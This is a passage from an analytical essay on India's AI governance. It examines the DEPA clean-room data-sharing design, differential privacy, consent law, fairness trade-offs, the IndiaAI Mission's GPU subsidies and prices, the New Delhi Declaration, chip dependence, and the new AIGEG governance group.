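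iSPIRT advertises the scheme with the phrase "Data never changes hands". Strictly speaking, the encrypted records may well travel to another machine, and what never changes hands is a readable copy. The hospital also has to trust the company that made the chips. Researchers have broken this kind of hardware before, for example with the Foreshadow attack on Intel processors in 2018.

The clean room stops the startup from reading the records, but the model could still leak them, because models sometimes memorise their training data. iSPIRT's volunteers note that attackers have extracted real names, phone numbers and private medical discussions from trained models. The design therefore adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. In its basic form, the training program M satisfies the limit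 if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one patient's record, and any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S].

Adding or removing one patient can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. Programmers achieve this by adding random noise during training. When ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so someone studying the finished model can learn almost nothing about whether a particular patient's record was in the data. When ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, and when ε is 10, it is about 22,000, which guarantees very little. Each further use of the records adds to the total ε. Ten training runs at 0.1 use up a "privacy budget" of 1, after which the system should refuse another run.

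When training ends, the startup receives the model if the release meets the contract's conditions. The records stay behind.

An auditor can then check a ledger containing the dataset card, contract signatures, attestation logs and amount of privacy budget spent. From these she can establish which dataset the startup used, under what terms, with which program and with how much noise. This is much better evidence than a firm's own transparency report. But she can't learn from the ledger whether the hospital's records were accurate, whether the hospital told its patients anything, or whether 1 or 10 would have been a more sensible privacy budget.

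### Who consents

The hospital consents, by signing the contract. The design works on "de-identified" bulk data and doesn't need a token from each patient.

iSPIRT defends this with a case from Canada. In 2004 the Canadian Stroke Network reported on a registry that needed each patient's consent. Among patients who gave it, 6.9 per cent died in hospital. Among the others, 21.7 per cent did. A model trained only on the first group would have badly underestimated how deadly strokes are. Much of the gap probably arose because very sick patients are hard to ask, and some die before anyone can. A tuberculosis model for India could go wrong in the same way if it left out poor rural patients who never filled in a form.

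This is a strong argument against requiring every patient to opt in, but it doesn't show that patients should have no say. A hospital could tell them about the project and let them opt out, which would leave out far fewer of the sickest patients. iSPIRT itself says that consent should stay wherever the law requires it.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act governs the use of personal data to train AI, but its requirements are unclear because, as LiveLaw's *Consent That Was Never Asked* points out, it excludes anonymised data without defining it. Under guidelines the European Union issued in July 2026, data isn't anonymous if someone can single out an individual's record, link records about the same person across datasets, or infer who the person is. Even without her name, the hospital record of a 34-year-old woman who has drug-resistant tuberculosis and comes from a small village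 could easily fail this test.

DEPA's designers know this, since they justify the clean room on the ground that simple anonymisation doesn't work. If they are right, records with only the names removed are arguably still personal data when they enter the clean room, and the hospital may need consent or some other legal basis after all. The act also won't be fully in force until May 2027, according to *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework* (Kazia and Kittane, 2026), so engineers who want their architecture to enforce "what law requires" are working from an unfinished law until then.

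### The October 2026 handbook

On 30 October 2026, Krishnan unveiled a handbook for DEPA for AI Training at a roundtable in Bengaluru where Sood was one of the speakers. Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) describes the handbook as a draft, and iSPIRT, which helped prepare it, calls it a draft for discussion.

A year earlier, the Guidelines devoted about a page to DEPA for AI Training and described it as something India could "potentially" apply. The handbook presents it as a national framework with four technical parts: a data exchange platform, electronic contracts, secure data environments and differential privacy. Most of these already appear in the 2023 design or in iSPIRT's earlier writing. The newer material is mostly about getting institutions to take part. *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) reports plans for pilots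 in finance and healthcare, agreements with other countries, and incentives. iSPIRT also points to a section on "data collaboratives", groups through which individuals could pool their data and bargain over its use.

The handbook says a "Data Deadlock" keeps useful data locked up in hospitals, banks and public agencies. Institutions fear privacy breaches and business risks, lack a trusted way to share, and often find that sharing costs them more than they gain. The handbook says its framework could add $500 billion of AI-driven value to India's economy by 2030. That figure is best read as a hope, because pilots in healthcare and finance were still only planned. The handbook also ties the framework to a ₹20–25 trillion credit gap for small businesses, but lenders can turn down a small business for many reasons besides missing data.

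The software isn't ready either. Makhana Mornings found that its public reference version is unfinished and not intended for production use. MeitY's committee had suggested that any techno-legal measure adopted should serve a clear regulatory objective and be likely to help many people. It also said that such measures tend to work best when they have already been tested. DEPA for AI Training has a clear objective and could affect millions of patients, but the healthcare pilot would be its first serious test on the kind of data it was built for.

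Critics have also questioned how new the handbook is. They cite Findata, Finland's health data agency, the secure data environments of Britain's National Health Service, and a brain tumour project led by Penn Medicine in the United States. iSPIRT's volunteers reply that the handbook combines existing parts in a new way. They compare it to UPI, which gave every bank a common way to use the existing QR code. The Penn project involved 71 institutions and, by their account, years of negotiating separate agreements, which a standard machine-readable contract might have shortened. This is a fair answer about novelty, but a common contract format saves time only if hospitals want to sign the contracts.

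### A rule that software can check

Consent is the easiest case for the techno-legal approach. In the second-opinion example, the software has to check that a token exists, that it covers these blood tests and this purpose, and that it hasn't expired. Each check has a yes-or-no answer, and a computer can make millions of them a day, applying the same rules each time.

Even here, the software checks only part of what the law requires. It can confirm that the patient pressed "agree", but it can't verify whether she understood the request or whether the clerk told her she wouldn't get treatment otherwise. It also compares the purpose on the token with the purpose submitted by the specialist's software, but the specialist could be lying.

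Withdrawal is harder still once a model is involved. The system can refuse access if the patient withdraws permission before the specialist opens the file, but if a model has already trained on her record, the record's influence is spread across the model's parameters and no one can simply delete it. Experts quoted in Business Standard's *Training AI models using data may need a rethink* think a firm can delete the stored data and keep the model. iSPIRT's volunteers say that truly removing a record means retraining from scratch "at a cost of millions of dollars". That is true of a large language model, but a hospital's tuberculosis model would probably cost far less to retrain. A duty to retrain small medical models periodically, without the records of people who have withdrawn, might be affordable long before anyone finds a way to remove a record's influence without retraining.

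### A rule that needs judgement

A regulator might want to know whether the tuberculosis model discriminates against rural patients. iSPIRT's volunteers suggest that when a dataset enters the clean room, the system could automatically compare its demographic make-up with a baseline set by regulators and correct any bias it finds. They stress that they are trying to encode only "specific, measurable requirements that regulators and courts have already defined", not an ideal of fairness.

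A check on the dataset can miss unfairness in the results. In the invented figures below, the hospital tests its model on 1,000 city patients and 1,000 rural patients, so the data is balanced.

| | City | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who relapse | 200 | 100 |
| Relapsing patients the model flags | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy patients the model flags | 80 | 90 |
| Share of relapses caught | 80% | 80% |
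| Share of all patients flagged | 24% | 17% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 47% |

The model is fair if fairness means catching the same share of relapses in both groups. It disadvantages rural patients if fairness means offering the same share of each group a nurse's call. It also fails if a flag should mean the same thing wherever the patient lives, because more than half of the rural flags are wrong. Better engineering can't always resolve this conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that several reasonable definitions of fairness can't all hold at once unless the model predicts perfectly or the outcome is equally common in each group.

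A person has to decide which row of the table matters, although software can calculate them all instantly. For nurses' phone calls, catching relapses probably matters most. If the hospital used the same model to decide who must stay in isolation, wrongly flagging healthy people would matter much more.

The numbers may also be wrong. A rural patient who relapses but can't afford the journey back to the hospital looks healthy in its records. The true rural rate could be as high as the city's, which would mean the model is missing many people and the table doesn't show it. Someone who knows the district might suspect this, but a program that compares the data with a baseline won't detect it.

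iSPIRT's reply therefore works only where a regulator has already chosen a measure and a threshold. The Guidelines list common standards on fairness among the things India still has to develop. Once they exist, a techno-legal system could apply them cheaply to every model that passes through it, which would be valuable. The difficult choice comes earlier, when someone has to write the standard.

Many useful rules fall between these two cases. MeitY's committee suggests techno-legal measures for automated decisions that affect "life or livelihood", which would include Telangana's welfare system. Software could block any cut to a family's rations until an official has recorded a review of the case. An official might then have noticed the mix-up over the car in the Hyderabad widow's case. The review wouldn't have helped her if the official had trusted the computer and approved the cut without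 checking.

### Lost performance and control after training

The committee warned that the privacy-enhancing technologies used in DEPA for AI Training can reduce a model's performance on some benchmarks, and that the system has only "a limited role" in governing what a model does once it is trained.

Differential privacy reduces performance because the noise that hides one patient also hides patterns that only a few patients share, so accuracy falls most for rare conditions and small groups. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) showed that accuracy fell more for under-represented groups, such as people with darker skin in a set of face images. A hospital that sets a strict privacy budget could therefore make its model less fair to the rural district. If a system enforces both a privacy rule and a fairness rule, there may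 be no model that passes both.

The limited control after training is the more serious of the two. An insurer might obtain the tuberculosis model and use it to turn away people who are likely to relapse. The patients' privacy would be intact, since nobody would have seen their records, but they would still be worse off. The hospital could forbid this in its contract, but once the startup has the model, the hospital would again have to rely on discovering a breach and suing. The committee therefore wanted algorithmic audits, transparency requirements and sector-specific regulation alongside DEPA, and acknowledged that techno-legal systems don't remove the need for ordinary rules.

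They also control only the data that passes through them. iSPIRT's volunteers argue that without DEPA's enforcement, AI developers will train on unauthorised data because nobody can detect it at scale. But DEPA can't detect it either if the developer stays outside the system. If a hospital administrator emails a spreadsheet to a friend's startup, the data bypasses the contract, the clean room and the ledger. To prevent this, India would have to make the system compulsory for some kinds of data or punish those who avoid it, and either would require a law or a regulator.

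### Can a log settle who is to blame?

Rahul Matthan expressed reservations about techno-legal regulation of AI in a January 2025 article. In particular, he doubted whether technical tools could establish who is liable for a harm when several firms contributed to it. iSPIRT published its reply to him in September, when he and iSPIRT's Sharad Sharma were both on the committee drafting the Guidelines. The presence of both men may help explain why the committee supported the approach only "where appropriate".

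iSPIRT's proposal is an "AI Chain", a shared log that would record who used which model or dataset, and when, without storing the content. Each entry would carry a mathematical link to the earlier ones, so that nobody could quietly alter it later. Web browsers already rely on similar logs to catch companies that issue false security certificates. iSPIRT's volunteers argue that India needs something like this because it lacks the judges and auditors to police AI for 1.4 billion people by hand.

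In their second reply, iSPIRT's volunteers conceded much of Matthan's point. They wrote that techno-legal approaches "may not be suited to directly assign liability" on their own, but that the log would give courts and regulators reliable evidence. They also said that any techno-legal system needs regular audits to confirm it still works, so India would still need some of the auditors it lacks. If the tuberculosis model missed a relapse and the patient died, the log could show which version of the model scored her and which staff member saw the result. A court would still have to decide whether the startup should have tested the model on rural patients, and whether the nurse should have called her anyway.

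## Inclusion as access to computing, data and models

In his CSIS talk, Sood treated access to computing, data and foundation models as a question of inclusion. According to IANS, he wanted these resources "not concentrated in a few geographies or companies", so that countries could build "context-specific solutions for their societies, languages, and public systems". A startup with access to a hospital's records, for example, still needs chips to train a model, and most startups can't afford many.

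Sood also used inclusion in other ways. IANS lists it with safety, accountability and transparency as a feature of Indian governance, where it most naturally means that AI systems should treat people fairly. He wanted developing countries to take an active part in AI. Here, inclusion concerns who shapes the technology and its rules.

Wide access to AI and fair treatment by it don't always go together. A startup in Patna could train a hiring model on subsidised chips, and the model could still discriminate against women. A single American company could own a model that treats everybody fairly. But MeitY's committee pointed out a practical link. Testing whether a model is fair to Indians takes representative Indian data and a lot of computing, so a country that lacks both has to rely on the developer's claims.

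"A few geographies or companies" also combines two complaints, one about where resources are concentrated and the other about which companies hold them. Moving chips from California to Mumbai addresses the first, but a student in Mumbai is no better off if a handful of Indian companies get nearly all of them. The December 2025 white paper from Sood's office covers both, including concentration within India. The Independent Directors Databank quotes the paper's aim of making resources available "beyond a limited set of large firms and major urban hubs".

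The white paper's remedy is to treat access to AI infrastructure as a public good, according to Upstox, an Indian investment platform. Economists reserve that term for things like lighthouses, which one ship can use without leaving less for the next. A dataset comes close because anyone can copy it, but only one user can have a given hour on a chip, so someone has to decide who gets it.

### Counting chips and datasets

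Sood's domestic claims mostly concern the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about ₹104 billion over five years. It mainly buys time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculations in AI. The figures below for August 2025 come from the Guidelines. Those for February 2026 come from the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) and, where there are two, also from MeitY's explainer, published five days later. The newest come from Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, and from the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

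| | August 2025 | February 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised GPUs | 38,231 | over 38,000 | over 38,000 |
| Datasets on AIKosh | 1,500 | 7,541, then over 9,500 | – |
| Models on AIKosh | 217 | 273 | – |
| Home-grown foundation models supported | 4 | 12 | 20 |

In IANS's paraphrase, Sood said the national platform AIKosh hosts "thousands of datasets and models". It has thousands of datasets but only hundreds of models. The dataset count rose by about 2,000 in five days, so either a large batch was added that week or two offices counted differently. By December 2025 the platform had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, or between three and four downloads per item, so many of the datasets can't have had many users yet.

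The number of GPUs has barely changed in a year, although MeitY's target is 100,000. According to Elets eGov, the Mission announced 20,000 more on 17 February 2026, which would bring the total to 58,000. In October the Mission was still taking bids for 10,000.

A listed GPU may not be running yet, either, because the Mission approves private companies to supply chips before they have bought and installed them. Outlook Business reported that at one point in 2025, suppliers had won approval for 34,333 GPUs, but only about 17,374 were installed and working.

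### Whether the computing is cheap

Sood said Indian users get high-performance computing well below global average prices. The government now quotes ₹65 per GPU per hour, which the Press Information Bureau calls nearly one third of the global average.

The comparison comes from the IT minister, Vaishnaw. In Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*, he gives an average Indian price of ₹115.85 an hour and a global rate of $2.50 to $3, or "approximately ₹259". But ₹259 corresponds to the $3 rate. At the same exchange rate, $2.50 is about ₹216, and ₹115.85 is more than half of that.

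NeGD (2025), the government's e-governance division, announced that the Mission would also subsidise up to 40 per cent of an eligible user's bill. The full subsidy would reduce ₹115.85 to about ₹70, close to the advertised ₹65. This discounted price is 27 to 32 per cent of the global prices Vaishnaw gave, so the government's claim of "nearly one third" is reasonable.

An average over very different chips can mislead, because someone who needs an expensive chip gets no benefit from the price of a cheaper one. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) gives the lowest bids as around ₹140 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a high-end chip popular for training large models, and ₹57 for Intel's Gaudi 2. With the full subsidy, the H100 costs ₹84, or between 32 and 39 per cent of Vaishnaw's global rate, assuming his rate is for chips of that class.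 Sood's claim therefore holds for the expensive chips too, at least for users the Mission approves.

An official told Business Standard that suppliers couldn't offer the Mission's prices to foreign customers because the government subsidises them, and that commercial rates "will have to be higher". The low prices therefore depend on continued subsidies and don't show that India has found a cheaper way to run chips.

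The India AI Mission has so far spent less than planned. *India AI Mission* (2026), a paper by the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, shows that the government cut the Mission's 2025–26 budget from ₹20 billion to ₹8 billion and set aside ₹10 billion for the following year. Including the ₹0.2 billion spent in 2024–25, the Mission will have used about 18 per cent of its five-year budget after three years.

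### The terms for home-grown models

Companies building India's own foundation models, which officials call "sovereign" models, have separate terms. The MeitY committee's Guidelines describe support of up to 25 per cent of a startup's computing costs, made up of 40 per cent grant and 60 per cent equity.

If a startup needs ₹100 of computing, the Mission contributes at most ₹25, of which ₹10 is a grant and ₹15 buys the government a share in the company. The startup pays the other ₹75.

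These terms are surprisingly ungenerous. A company building a national model gets only ₹10 of the ₹100 free, though such models are supposed to be the priority, while an ordinary startup that wants to run a chatbot can get ₹40 off and keep all its shares. Yet the Press Information Bureau repeated the 25 per cent figure in February 2026.

A person familiar with the scheme gave a very different account in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, saying that it covers all computing costs for foundation-model builders and that the 40 per cent subsidy is for everyone else. The source is anonymous, but the Mission's funding commitments fit this account better. By October 2026 it had committed ₹10.58 billion to model builders. If that were only a quarter of their costs, a few young companies would have to find another ₹32 billion between them.

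According to the Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, the government is set to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam, one of the best-known model builders, in return for subsidised computing. Investors were valuing the company at $1.5 billion, which would make the stake worth $15–30 million. Taxpayers would get something back if Sarvam does well, but the government would own part of a company whose products it may also have to regulate.

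### Who gets it

The ₹10.58 billion figure comes from an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals on the Mission's computing portal. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan use it to criticise the policy in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* Sixteen approvals for foundation-model builders accounted for 83 per cent of the subsidy committed by 8 October 2026. Government departments and state-owned companies received another 12.5 per cent, and researchers, students and fellows received 0.8 per cent. Less than 4 per cent was left for everyone else, including most startups.

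Some researchers received a subsidy of ₹18. At the 40 per cent rate, that is the subsidy on ₹45 of computing, which buys less than an hour on a Gaudi 2.

Some of this imbalance is unavoidable. Training a large model takes thousands of chips for months, while a student's experiment may need one chip for a weekend, so a fair system would still send most of the money to a few big projects. Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY India, told Singh that India should go further and concentrate its GPUs on "a few deserving players", because scale matters so much for frontier models. If those companies let others download and adapt their models, researchers could benefit without applying for chips.

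That answer works only if chips are scarce, and by October 2026 they weren't. Students could be given more time on idle chips without taking any from Sarvam. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard, and the government was planning to let suppliers sell their spare capacity to anyone in the world. In the new bidding round it will buy five years of GPU time in advance, so that suppliers get paid whether or not Indian users need it.

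Judging by ANI's figures, small users also seem to be taking up little of the computing capacity. By August the government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, enough to run 38,000 chips for about ten days. That total presumably excludes the model builders, since their subsidy alone would pay for roughly ten times as many hours at the average price.

How the scheme works may explain some of the unused capacity. Abhijeet Kate of digiCloud Solutions told Singh that more than 60 per cent of the startups requesting access want to run models for customers, which requires steady computing at a predictable price. Contracts are short, and a seven-day limit on leases puts longer jobs at risk. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, mentioned past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a government supercomputing system for AI. He also warned that first-come-first-served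 allocation favours institutions already good at writing proposals. He would give researchers in safety and Indian languages a basic allocation with very little paperwork, which seems an easy improvement while capacity is spare.

### Chips or data

A more basic criticism is that the Mission should prioritise data over computing, which takes more than 40 per cent of its budget. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, and that a GPU bought today will be outdated within a few years. Sahdev sees India's real advantage in its languages, 22 with official status and hundreds more without it, which foreign companies can't be relied on to record properly.

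Subbarao made a similar point to Singh, saying that even 50,000 H100s would be no help without enough text in Indian languages to train on.

Sahdev's argument is strong for most Indian startups, which build tools by adapting an existing model to a local purpose and don't need thousands of chips. It is weaker for companies that want to compete with the leading American and Chinese models, because they need the computing now. If they wait for the price to fall, they will have to compete with whatever their rivals have built by then. But the idle chips support Sahdev's argument. If extra GPU time is going unsold, the next rupee would probably do more good if spent on recording and labelling speech.

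Sood proposed to judge success by "widely shared public value", not by either input. The numbers on that measure are still small, with ANI reporting 62 prototype applications and 20 in use by August 2026. Bhashini, a government translation service that began before the Mission, better illustrates what he might mean. It covers more than 36 languages and helps people who can't comfortably read or write to use public services.

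### What the summit delivered

Sood expected the AI Impact Summit to seek progress on global governance and safety as well as wider access. Three weeks after his talk, the summit ended with the New Delhi Declaration, which the Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has published in full.

The declaration's signatories "recognize the importance" of making AI resources more affordable. They also "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they call "voluntary and non-binding". In diplomatic language, taking note of a document is about the weakest way to acknowledge it. The declaration doesn't specify a sum of money, a number of chips or a deadline.

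The declaration's passage on safety is similar. The signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions, and mention a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of testing tools and good practice. The word "safety" does not appear in the declaration. Safety did come up in New Delhi, where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented an international scientific report on AI risks, according to *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) from Brookings, a Washington think tank. But Brookings describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

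The New Delhi Declaration had 88 signatories when the summit closed and 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry now lists 92, made up of 90 countries, the European Union and a UN fund for agricultural development. They include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, are not on the list.

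The American signature suggests that the declaration requires little of anyone. The United States had refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI". His government endorsed the declaration anyway. Brookings takes this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation, though it may also just mean that signing carried no obligations.

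Developing countries gained some influence over the agenda. India, Egypt and Kenya led the working group on access to AI resources, and Brookings thinks the shift from safety to the spread of AI reflects what much of the world wants. This is a change from the first summit, in Britain in 2023, which was a closed meeting about risks. But the declaration gives these countries no vote or lasting role in making rules. The next summit will be in Geneva.

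The summit's more tangible result was a boost to investment, which Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, puts at $200 billion. Some of the largest investments in Indian AI infrastructure come from companies such as Google and Amazon, so this money could bring a great deal of computing to India but leave it under the control of the companies that already have the most.

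### Foreign chips and foreign models

Even the computing that India subsidises depends on American technology. In the Mission's first round, suppliers were to provide 18,693 GPUs, and at least 77 per cent of them were Nvidia's. Business Standard also names Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google as makers of the Mission's chips. Like Nvidia, all four are American. MeitY acknowledged in March 2026 that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*.

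This risk has a precedent. Kratsios reminded his audience in New Delhi that the previous American administration had adopted export rules that put India in a "second tier" of countries for AI technology. President Trump repealed them. India presumably welcomed the repeal, but it had no say in either decision.

The same worry about models arose in November 2026, when Sarvam announced that it would offer customers several Chinese models alongside its own. Critics asked why a company that had received public money for an Indian model was selling access to Chinese ones. Sarvam answered that the service runs on GPUs it bought with private investment, and the government found no misuse of its support, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (*सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद*, 2026). Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan consider the questions legitimate but are more worried about the industry around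 Sarvam. They blame India's shortage of companies making chips, software libraries or security products for AI on a policy of picking a few champions.

Chips and models create different kinds of dependence. The Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and nobody in China can switch off a copy running in India. Sarvam could keep using its copy for years, but would fall behind if newer versions stopped coming. Chips wear out and go out of date, so India has to keep buying replacements from the seller.

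The usual reply is that hardly any country can avoid depending on others for AI. Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies argue that most countries cannot feasibly control every layer of AI, from chips to applications. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government identifies where it depends on others, buys from several suppliers, and invests its own money where it can make a difference. They cite India as a good example because it builds on its digital public infrastructure and its languages and doesn't try to make everything itself.

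Joshi (2026) reaches a similar view in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, based on a deal signed alongside the summit. G42, a state-owned technology group in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to set up a large supercomputer in India. The Emirates will pay for it, the American company Cerebras is a partner, and the chips are American. Indian rules will apply, including a requirement to keep the data in India. Joshi also cites a worldwide count of AI infrastructure projects in which Nvidia supplied the GPUs for 52 per cent, so India's position is not unusual.

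This reply is convincing about self-sufficiency. Sood never asked for that, only for countries to be able to build what they need, which they can do with imported chips as long as the imports continue. The reply is less convincing about control. The Emirati deal gives India authority over the data and another source of money, but another American export rule could still delay spare parts or the next machine. American officials also favor this version of sovereignty. Kratsios came to New Delhi to promote "strategic autonomy" built on American chips.

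Buying from more companies won't remove that risk while they all answer to the same government. India also hopes to have its own GPUs within two years, according to *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years* in Tom's Hardware. Early versions would probably be much slower than Nvidia's, and India might still need a foreign factory to make them.

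## AI governance as economic and strategic policy

Chips also came into Sood's argument that AI governance is no longer a "niche policy area". As Jayaraman reports it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI has spread across whole economies and now serves as their digital backbone.
2. A country's ability in AI increasingly goes together with its competitiveness in computing, data, chips, cyber resilience and supply chains.
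3. The infrastructure behind AI uses a lot of electricity and will use much more by 2030.
4. AI governance is therefore a core element of economic strategy, public trust and sustainable development.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they show only that AI matters to the economy. If governance means rules about how firms build and use AI, it doesn't follow that governance matters to the economy as well. Cars are also important to India's economy, but few people would call seat belt rules a core element of economic strategy.

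### What counts as governance

Sood's conclusion works because the Guidelines use "governance" to mean more than regulation. MeitY's committee also includes "education, infrastructure development, diplomacy, and institution building." Two of its six groups of recommendations, on infrastructure and on training, contain hardly any rules for firms. In this sense, the government governs AI when it buys computing time, teaches police to investigate AI-enabled crime or sends a delegation to the G20.

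That definition makes the conclusion almost automatically true. It also means a government can report progress on AI governance without protecting anyone. The number of datasets on the national platform grew about sixfold between August 2025 and February 2026, while the incident database was still a proposal.

Some rules about AI are economic policy in their own right because they determine who can build what. Copyright is an example. Indian law allows "fair dealing" with protected works for private use and research, but the committee reads this exception as non-commercial and thinks it may not cover much of modern AI training. It favours an exception for text and data mining, with some protection for copyright holders, and notes that the EU, Japan, Singapore and Britain already have versions of one. It left the details to a separate committee that the government's industry department had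 set up in April 2025. Whatever the government decides will move money between industries, because a startup in Pune that can't legally train on Indian newspapers is at a disadvantage against one in Tokyo, and a newspaper loses out if anyone can use its archive for free.

The Guidelines also support IANS's "strategic" reading of the talk. The committee calls AI governance "a critical element of foreign diplomacy" and cites the American and Chinese AI action plans as evidence. Its list of risks includes disruption from geopolitical instability and market concentration. The committee mentions a secure cluster of 3,000 advanced GPUs, then under construction, for "sovereign and strategic applications".

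Officials sometimes use "strategic" without meaning security. Before the summit, the Press Information Bureau called AI a "strategic national tool" and gave its purpose as wider access to technology.

### How much of the electricity is AI's

Sood's energy figures come from the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI*, published in April 2025. The agency estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and projected 945 TWh for 2030. That is about 2.3 times the 2024 figure, or growth of about 14.7 per cent a year.

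These figures cover all data centres, including those that handle email, video and bank records. The agency's closest measure of AI's electricity use is the electricity used by "accelerated" servers, which contain GPUs or similar chips. It expected these servers' electricity use to grow by 30 per cent a year and to account for almost half of the total increase of 530 TWh.

Growth of 30 per cent a year multiplies consumption by about 4.8 over six years, so if the increase is around 250 TWh, these servers must have used about 65 TWh in 2024 and would use about 315 TWh in 2030. AI's share of data-centre electricity would then rise from roughly 16 per cent to a third, not counting the electricity used for cooling. AI therefore accounted for a small part of the 415 TWh but was likely to be the largest single source of growth.

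The 945 TWh figure is a projection from one scenario, and it is already old for a field that changes as quickly as AI. It could prove too high if chips become more efficient than expected, or too low if use is heavier.

Even if the projection is right, it supports Sood's conclusion less than he suggests. The world's aluminium smelters use roughly 1,000 TWh a year, more than twice what data centres used in 2024, and governments manage that demand through ordinary energy policy. Data centres pose a particular difficulty because they cluster in a few places and a company can often build one faster than a utility can build the power lines to supply it, but this is mainly a problem for electricity planners.

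The Guidelines' infrastructure chapter covers data, computing, digital public infrastructure and investment, but not power supply. The seventh sutra encourages resource-efficient development and smaller models, but sets no target.

The large demand for electricity will come from private data centres, including those that India courted at the summit, rather than from the government's own computing programme. If each of the programme's 38,000 subsidised chips drew 1.5 kilowatts around the clock, cooling included, they would together use about half a terawatt-hour a year.

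### From the AIGG to the AIGEG

In April 2026, the government partly involved the people who run the economy in AI governance, as one would expect if such governance really is a core part of economic strategy.

MeitY's committee proposed an AI Governance Group (AIGG) with the PSA as chair. The ministry instead set up the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) under Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), a two-page memorandum of 13 April, lists the group's ten members and nine tasks.

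| | AIGG (proposed) | AIGEG (created) |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | PSA | IT minister |
| Ministries and departments | IT, home affairs, external affairs, science, telecoms | IT, economic affairs, science, telecoms |
| Regulators | Banking, securities, telecoms, competition, data protection and others | None |
| Advisers | NITI Aayog, PSA's office | NITI Aayog, PSA, chief economic adviser |
| National security | Through the home ministry | National Security Council Secretariat |
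| Tasks | Coordination, strategy, oversight, promotion, study of risks | The same, plus deployment and jobs |
| Power to fine or license firms | None | None |

The first six tasks repeat the committee's proposal almost word for word. The group is to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, oversee national initiatives, promote beneficial uses, and study risks and gaps in the law. It may also issue guidelines to hold firms accountable for breaking local laws. But its legal basis is a ministry's memorandum rather than an Act of Parliament, and it has no penalties of its own. The memorandum doesn't give it a budget, a meeting schedule or a duty to publish.

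The last three tasks are new and explain the word "Economic" in the name. The group is to draw up a ten-year roadmap for deploying AI, including which jobs AI will affect and where. It is to assess effects on the labour market in advance and plan for them, taking account of informal work, which is how most Indians earn a living. It is also to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".

The idea came partly from the Economic Survey, the annual review by the office of the chief economic adviser, who now sits on the group. According to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*, the Survey had called for an authority that could align AI deployment with "labour realities and social stability priorities".

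The sorting exercise, the most original part of the remit, uses four criteria listed in the memorandum: data, skills, legal frameworks, and the labour market's capacity to adjust. For example, the group could mark software that replaces call-centre staff as "defer" because a town that depends on call centres might not be able to absorb the job losses, even though the data exists, plenty of engineers can build the software and no law forbids it.

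It isn't clear what would happen next. The government can tell its own departments to wait, but the group cannot stop a private company. The criteria also leave out the risk of harm to the people a system makes decisions about, unless one counts it under legal frameworks. Telangana's welfare system might have scored quite well, since the state had the data and software, and few officials stood to lose their jobs.

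The change of chair helps because a cabinet minister has political weight and can take a dispute to other ministers, whereas a scientific adviser can persuade ministries but can't overrule them. But Vaishnaw also runs the railways and the information and broadcasting ministry, so he has to divide his time between those and AI. Sood, who would have led the AIGG, is one of ten members.

The list of members has other odd gaps. The labour ministry has no seat, although the group has to plan for job losses. The external affairs ministry, which the committee had included, is also missing, although the group oversees India's strategy on AI governance. Aryan (2026) reports in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that officials expected the group to concentrate funding on a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education. The ministries for those sectors aren't members either.

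### The expert committee, and what the two bodies have done

A second memorandum, MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), created a panel to advise the group. The ministry's top civil servant chairs it. The other members are Professors Ravindran and Rajat Moona (the director of IIT Gandhinagar) and representatives of three industry bodies: NASSCOM, the Data Security Council of India (DSCI) and the hardware makers' association MAIT. NASSCOM founded DSCI, so two of the three industry seats belong to closely related organisations.

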